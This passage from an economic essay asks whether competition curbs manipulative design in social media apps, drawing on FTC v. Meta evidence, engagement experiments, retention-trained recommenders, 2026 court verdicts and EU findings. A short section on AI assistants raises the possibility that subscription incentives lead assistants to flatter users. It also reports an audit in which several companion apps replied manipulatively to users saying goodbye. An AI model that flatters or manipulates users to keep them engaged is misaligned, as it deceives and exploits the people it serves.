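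| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Apart from web browsers, no other app had a ratio much above 1. The court considered this the best evidence of what people regard as alternatives to Meta's apps.

Instagram, which Meta also owns, gained the most from Facebook relative to its size. A company that owns its closest rival loses less when users leave, so it has less reason to avoid manipulating them. In the earlier calculation, a patient company lost money on a trick that brought in less than about 33 cents for each dollar of monthly income. If a sister app recovered 30% of the value of each lost user, that threshold would fall to about 23 cents.

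### When an app disappears

Outages and bans have also shown where people turn when an app is suddenly unavailable.

| Event | Duration | Where people went |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |
| Meta outage, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained most, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| India's ban on TikTok, 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose by over 60% and on Instagram by 150% |
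| TikTok's US shutdown, January 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72% and on Facebook by 10% or 12%, depending on the data used |

India's ban is the only one of these events to last long enough for people to settle into new habits. To estimate its effect, List built a "synthetic" India, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier use of the apps had followed the same pattern. After nine months, time on Facebook in synthetic India had not changed, and time on Instagram had risen by only about 25%. Indians were therefore spending about twice as long on Instagram as they would have without the ban (2.5/1.25 = 2).

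During TikTok's American shutdown, YouTube tracked people who tried to open the app and, after finding it down, opened something else within five minutes. They spent the most time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram.

These figures show that the apps compete for the same hours, but not how much of the lost TikTok time people spent away from all such apps. Knowing that would help to establish whether people who lose one absorbing service spend less time on such services overall or just switch to another.

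### Why quick switching can mislead

Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and three other economists (2026) ask the appeals court to reverse the ruling, arguing in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* that Boasberg committed the "Cellophane fallacy". The name comes from a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court found that Du Pont, the maker of cellophane, had no monopoly because customers could switch to other wrappings, even though cellophane cost two to seven times as much. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers, so people's readiness to switch at that price does not show that competition has kept the price low.

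On this view, List's participants may have given up Facebook so readily because Meta had already made it about as bad as they would accept. Salop and colleagues add that people's behavior during an outage is poor evidence of how they would respond to a small, lasting decline in quality. People may go to an air-conditioned cinema to stay cool during a power cut, but competition from cinemas does not keep electricity prices down.

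Boasberg had considered the fallacy and thought it mattered little here. It would not change which apps people rank as the closest alternatives, and it cannot explain why they turned to Meta's apps when TikTok went down. He also noted that advertising, the main way Meta had supposedly made its apps worse, has little effect on how much people use them.

His reply is fairly strong on whether TikTok and YouTube are rivals, but the economists' point still matters for manipulation. In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, the platform adds unwanted viewing until the user is about to quit. Its users would leave if it got even slightly worse, so they would appear very ready to switch in an experiment like List's. Such an experiment can show that users have a limit, but not how much harm they tolerate before reaching it.

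### Four apps that became alike

Facebook and Instagram once mainly showed people what their friends had posted. By January 2025, content from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely short ones made by strangers and picked by an algorithm. In the previous two years, the share of time spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

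Competition drove much of this change. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and as it spread among young adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta copied TikTok's format by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. YouTube added a similar feature called Shorts, and Snapchat added one called Spotlight. TikTok told Australian regulators that Reels, Shorts and its own videos are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable in function and user experience".

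TikTok has also copied its rivals by adding a tab for friends' videos, but people spend only about 1% of their TikTok time there.

Someone who finds an endless feed of recommended videos hard to put down therefore gains little by switching among these apps. Hirschman described a similar situation, in which unhappy customers circulate among firms with the same fault and no firm's revenue falls.

Rivalry was only one cause of the move to recommended video. Phones, mobile data and the software that picks videos all improved. Old friend lists filled up with people users no longer knew, and people posted less in public and sent more private messages. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the app was running out of friends' posts to show. A company without rivals might have made the same move, though perhaps more slowly.

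### Two readings of the Reels experiment

Instagram's experiment withholding Reels from some users gives the most direct evidence of what this competition produced. The 48% rise in time spent came mostly from longer visits. If people opened the app exactly 10% more often, each visit lasted about a third longer (1.48/1.10 ≈ 1.35). The chance of quitting fell by only 5%, so if 10% of the people without Reels quit, about 9.5% of those with it would have.

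Mosseri, Instagram's head, testified that he could think of nothing else that had ever increased time spent by nearly as much. A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results.

Boasberg thinks Meta gave its customers what they wanted. People with Reels came back more often and quit less, and nobody made them open the app. Meta also gave up income to offer the feature, because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the app. TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. It is hard to see why a company would accept that loss to push a feature people did not like.

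Competition may instead have selected the format that is hardest to put down. Time spent rose far more than the number of visits, and people decide whether to keep watching when they are most tempted. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competing platforms choose addictive designs for this reason when users have little time to spare. Mosseri described a contest in which a gain of 0.01% counts as a win. Teams that judge their work this way are likely to keep whatever lengthens visits, unless another measure shows harm.

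Meta gave up advertising income, but this fits both readings, since a patient company would do so for a feature people love or for one they cannot resist. The rise in visits is better evidence for Boasberg's view, because people can more easily decide against using the app before they open it. But habit and notifications also prompt visits. Frequent use does not rule out regret either, since many of the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study opened the app even though they would have preferred a world without it.

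### What the legal question leaves out

Courts usually define a market by asking whether a company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. Because these apps are free, Boasberg asked instead whether such a company would gain by making them about 5% worse, or whether too many users would cut back. Under this test, a fall in use is the sign that quality has dropped. If manipulation makes people use an app more, then by the same reasoning the manipulation would count as an improvement.

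The judge also measured market shares mainly by time spent, so an app could raise its measured share by keeping people longer than they wanted. Time is a sensible measure in a monopoly case because advertising income depends on it. The FTC and Meta were arguing over whether users have a substitute, so neither had to show whether the substitute is less manipulative.

On quality, Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. But he left open whether today's apps, though better, are still worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition, because direct proof about such an alternative is hard to find. The trial evidence also does not settle whether more competition would instead make the apps more absorbing.

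He also wrote that the quality of Meta's apps is mostly the same for everyone, since all users get the same features, speed and privacy practices, and only the number of ads varies. But the order of posts and videos also varies from person to person, and a ranking system would manipulate users through that order.

### Paying to avoid ads

Some services promise to take less from their users. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp had roughly 450 million monthly users, carried no advertisements, and charged many users about a dollar a year. It grew despite this restraint, although it had no feed to tune and people may have chosen it mainly because it was cheaper than text messages.

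By contrast, hardly any Europeans pay for the ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram that Meta introduced in November 2023. In 2025, after Meta had cut the price, its chief revenue officer testified that the share was about 0.007%, according to Engadget's *What we've learned from the FTC v. Meta antitrust trial*. The Current reports that a British version costs £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 on phones.

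People will pay to avoid ads if they dislike them enough. Boasberg contrasted the European figure with the $17.99 a month that Netflix charges for its ad-free plan. YouTube, whose free version interrupts videos with ads, said in March 2025 that it had 125 million subscribers to its paid plans, including people on free trials and those who subscribe only to music.

None of this measures demand for less manipulation. Someone who pays Meta no longer sees ads, but their feed is no easier to stop scrolling.

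European law also requires Meta to offer a free version that uses less personal data for ads. Meta introduced one in November 2024. The European Commission (2025), which had found Meta's original choice between paying and full tracking unlawful, announced that Meta would release a revised version in January 2026. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how many people chose it.

If few users choose limited personalization, the way Meta presents the choice may be part of the reason. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that in January 2026 users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Only those who accepted ads could then choose between full and limited personalization, and Meta warned them that the limited version might pause their browsing for ad breaks. In the 2024 design, a screen told users they were "all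 set" before they had reached the second choice. BEUC has filed complaints against Meta and is not neutral, but its analysis reproduces the screens.

### Gentler feeds and optional tools

Mastodon and Bluesky let people read posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order, instead of ranking everything by predicted engagement. Both have stayed far smaller than Meta's Threads. But Threads started with Instagram's contact lists, so the gap does not show how many people would choose a chronological feed if their friends were also on the platform.

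Facebook itself recently added a gentler product, a Friends tab that shows only friends' content and had no ads at the time of the trial. A Meta executive explained that the company first wants to make sure people like a new product. Meta also started its mobile feed with few ads, and the share of ads there tripled between 2014 and 2022. The lack of ads in the Friends tab may therefore be temporary, like the low early prices in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

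Instagram also offers tools for using it less, including Take a Break, launched in 2021, and Quiet Mode, launched in 2023. Four US states suing Meta over harm to children raised these tools at a trial that began in August 2026. SBS reports that a lawyer for Colorado questioned Mosseri about how few people used them, and that he disputed that adoption remains low. Ortutay (2026) says he objected to the lawyer's emphasis on the numbers. The Next Web reports that the jury also heard that Meta had refused to turn on a safety tool for teenagers by default.

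Low use of an optional tool is weak evidence that people do not want it. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits that constrained them once someone had guided them through the setup. A rival that turned on such limits by default might attract some of these people, but it would have less of their time to sell to advertisers.

### AI assistants without ads

Makers of AI assistants compete more visibly over restraint. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Anthropic responded by advertising its assistant, Claude, as ad-free. No one can tell from Claude's user numbers how much this promise matters, because people also choose an assistant for its price and how well it writes or codes.

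A company that drops ads has one less reason to steer conversations towards products or prolong them, but if it sells subscriptions, it still has a reason to flatter users so that they renew. Its assistant could therefore be just as sycophantic as one with ads, and users would have to compare how the assistants behave rather than how the companies make money.

In the audit of goodbyes, the companion app Flourish produced no manipulative replies, while the other five apps all did. People who want a companion that lets them leave can therefore find one, whereas short-video apps don't offer a feed that ends. A new user could notice the difference between companion apps in a first short chat, but nobody knows how many who notice then switch to the less manipulative app.

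## Whether companies plan as far ahead as the argument assumes

Even if unhappy users can find a less manipulative rival, their departure restrains a company only if someone there measures the loss and cares about it. The executives' argument assumes that a company plans years ahead, but its ranking software and staff may operate on much shorter timescales.

### Return visits as a training reward

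The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou trains its ranking system to bring people back sooner, as Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Each time a user needs more videos, the system chooses eight weights, one for each predicted reaction, such as a like or a comment. It then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. When the user leaves the app, a clock starts, and it stops when the user returns. The system learns to minimize

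T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time away after the current visit, T₂ the time away after the next one, and so on.

The engineers set γ to 0.95 per visit, which worked better than the other values they tried. This gives the system a planning horizon of roughly 20 visits, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. For someone who opens the app three times a day, that is about a week. An outcome a month later counts only about 1% as much as one immediately after the current visit.

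Time away also depends on things the app does not control, such as the day of the week, so the engineers divide it by the time the system predicted and cap the result at 3. A user who never comes back therefore counts no more in the reward for any one visit than a user who stays away three times as long as predicted. The cap probably keeps rare long absences from distorting the training, but it also hides most of the loss when a user leaves for good.

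People return hours or days later, so the system learns slowly from return visits alone. The engineers also reward it for time watched and for likes, follows, comments and shares, which Cai and colleagues say tend to accompany return visits. After about 100 days of a live test, people opened the app 0.45% more often than under the earlier method, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. The number of daily users increased slowly for 80 days and then sharply, so a shorter test would have missed much of the gain.

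Pinterest's 2026 method similarly relies on behaviour that predicts visits over the next two weeks. Both companies optimize for return visits, but only over days or weeks. Neither system's reward depends on whether people return because they like the service or because they cannot stop using it.

Planning only a few weeks ahead may be bad for users. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, three weeks of lighter use weakened a habit, whereas Pandora's listeners took over a year to respond fully to extra ads. A system that plans a few weeks ahead could therefore learn to build habits without learning what the company loses when people eventually tire of the service and leave.

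### Why a two-week test can mislead

Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for a week or two. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024), by a researcher at the review site Yelp, shows how such a test can favour a change that eventually shrinks the service.

In Ma's model, new users arrive at a steady rate, and each existing user leaves in any period with probability

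(1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations the user gets, and e is everything else that makes the user likely to stay, which the company cannot see. The number of users settles where departures equal arrivals. A new algorithm changes this level, but the service may take many periods to reach the new one.

Ma simulates a service whose recommendations are good for half of new users (q = 0.75) and poor for the other half (q = 0.25). A new algorithm raises the lower score to about 0.44 and reduces the higher one to about 0.70. People with poor recommendations leave quickly, so improving their recommendations soon affects the number of users. People with good recommendations leave slowly, so the damage takes longer to appear, but they outnumber the other group three to one among current users. By Ma's formulas, the service has about 0.4% more users after one period and 3.5% fewer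 in the long run. The number of users stays above its original level until the seventh period. A one-period test would show better recommendations on average and fewer people leaving, although both measures eventually get worse.

A simpler example shows how the departure of dissatisfied users can mislead a manager. Suppose 1,000 people each use an app for 5 hours a week. A new feed raises this to 5.3 hours for 800 of them. The other 200 dislike the feed. They keep using the app for 5 hours a week, but each week 5% of those still in this group quit. Nobody else joins or leaves.

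| Time after the change | Users remaining | Total hours a week | Compared with the old feed | Hours per remaining user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 981 | 5,143 | +2.9% | 5.24 |
| 6 weeks | 947 | 4,975 | −0.5% | 5.25 |
| 26 weeks | 853 | 4,504 | −9.9% | 5.28 |
| 52 weeks | 814 | 4,309 | −13.8% | 5.29 |

After two weeks, the new feed looks like a success. A manager who checks only average hours per remaining user will still think so a year later, because the average rises as people who dislike the feed leave.

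Ma's model is idealized, and he says it does not apply to monopolies whose users have nowhere else to go. He notes it is unclear whether even Kuaishou's test, which he says lasted 150 days, was long enough. He also asks whether a company could keep postponing the decline with one short-term boost after another, but leaves the question open.

### What companies reward their staff for

Long holdout experiments would catch many of these mistakes, but they are rare. Although a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, most platforms run no holdout longer than three months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Facebook's long-running comparison of users with and without ads is therefore unusual. The institute spoke to platform designers and product managers for the commentary but does not say how many companies its findings cover.

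The institute also found that companies often tie performance ratings closely to engagement, and that promotions and bonuses can depend on those ratings. A product manager whose bonus depends on this year's figures has little reason to worry about users who will leave next year, even if the company's owners have reason to. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm that knows when it will close likewise has little reason to worry about losing customers after that date.

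Short deadlines can also lead companies to abandon changes that would help users. The institute gives the example of a feature that cuts annoying notifications. Daily use might dip at first, and the team might drop the feature before it had time to improve retention.

Longer tests would not fully solve the problem if they still counted only return visits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) therefore defines value by what people want on reflection, and recommends relying on users' stated preferences, or on surveys where users have stated none. It treats widespread regret or loss of self-control among users as a sign that a platform is failing them, which could happen even if the company plans ten years ahead.

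### Facebook gave up minutes but protected visits

Facebook has sometimes accepted a large fall in use. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and media. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run. Later that month he reported that changes already in place, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

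Facebook's decision to give up minutes of use is hard to explain if it cared only about the next click. But the change did not necessarily make the feed less manipulative. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook had also been worried about a decline in comments and other interactions, and that its researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

Facebook was less willing to lose visits. *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that the company had trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed and did not reduce visits.

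In these two cases, Facebook gave visits priority over minutes, as a company concerned with retention would. But a fall in visits during a test may not last, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality filters showed. The stronger version might also have kept more people in the long run, or it might have continued to lose them, since Cunningham reports that some harmful content attracts users.

### Time goals and young users

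At the 2026 trial in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to press reports. Later milestones for Instagram had average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta once had goals for time spent but had moved away from them, and that the milestones were a performance check for senior managers, not targets.

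Other documents concerned children. A 2018 presentation argued that to "win big with teens", Instagram had to bring them in as "tweens", meaning children of about 9 to 12. Another document reportedly found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg accused Lanier of mischaracterizing his position, and said that Meta had discussed versions of its services that children could use safely.

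Managers might set the time goals to raise this year's advertising income or to build a lasting habit, so the goals are consistent with either short-term or long-term planning. The interest in young users is clearer evidence of long-term planning, since Mosseri testified that Instagram earns less from teenagers than from any other age group.

Suppose a teenager brings in 20 cents a month for five years and $1 a month after that, and has a 99.5% chance of staying each month. An adult brings in $1 a month from the start and has a 98% chance of staying each month. A company with a monthly discount factor of 0.5 values the teenager at 40 cents and the adult at $1.96. A more patient company, with a discount factor of 0.99, values the teenager at about $35 and the adult at about $34. Only the more patient company has a reason to compete hard for the teenager.

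It matters whether the documents show short-sightedness or patience. Longer experiments and bonuses tied to retention might lead Meta to treat users better if it is short-sighted, but could help it build habits more effectively if it is already patiently investing in them. Meta's interest in early joiners does not show that it manipulates them, since people may stay for years because they like the app or because their friends are on it. Lawyers also choose the documents that help their case.

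A company can also think long-term about gaining users but not about losing them. Its records show how long people who joined at 11 have stayed, but it needs a long experiment to find out how many people a particular feature drives away. Meta could therefore value early joiners highly and still approve features based on a two-week test.

### The verdicts

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn them. It awarded the plaintiff $6 million (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

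A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March, ordering it to pay a $375 million penalty for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge in the same case found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its apps longer. He ruled that this had created a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Meta said it would appeal.

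Neither case required proof that manipulation was profitable in the long run, but the payments could affect whether it is. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion and reports that investors seemed unconcerned by the combined $942 million, which is less than six days of that profit. Yet the payments come to about $440 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents. The same amount per person across the United States would be about $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit. Other courts may award far less, and appeals may reduce these sums, but a company planning for the long term would have to take the possibility of similar awards seriously.

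In October, a judge in a separate case ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The amount is over 40% of Meta's 2025 profit, but the case was not about addictive design.

### Rules that apply even if nobody leaves

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform can break this law even if it loses no users.

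The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), saying that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use its apps at night and that its tools for limiting use are easy to dismiss. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement.

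On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued further findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in a subject such as sadness or body image by showing more and more of it. The Commission accuses TikTok of assessing this risk inadequately and doing too little to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences users state explicitly.

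All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok rejected the February findings as "categorically false" and the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the case against Meta as contestable.

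A fine can make a manipulative trick unprofitable even if the trick brings users back, but the fine has to be larger for a patient company. In the earlier example, a trick that made users more likely to stay was worth about 33 cents a month in future income to a patient company, but only about one cent to a short-sighted one. The expected penalty per user would have to exceed that future income plus whatever the trick earned immediately.

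The choice of remedy matters too. If TikTok trained its system on return visits instead of viewing time, the system could still learn to build habits. Giving more weight to users' stated preferences would help them more, as long as TikTok did not then adjust those weights to maximize return visits.
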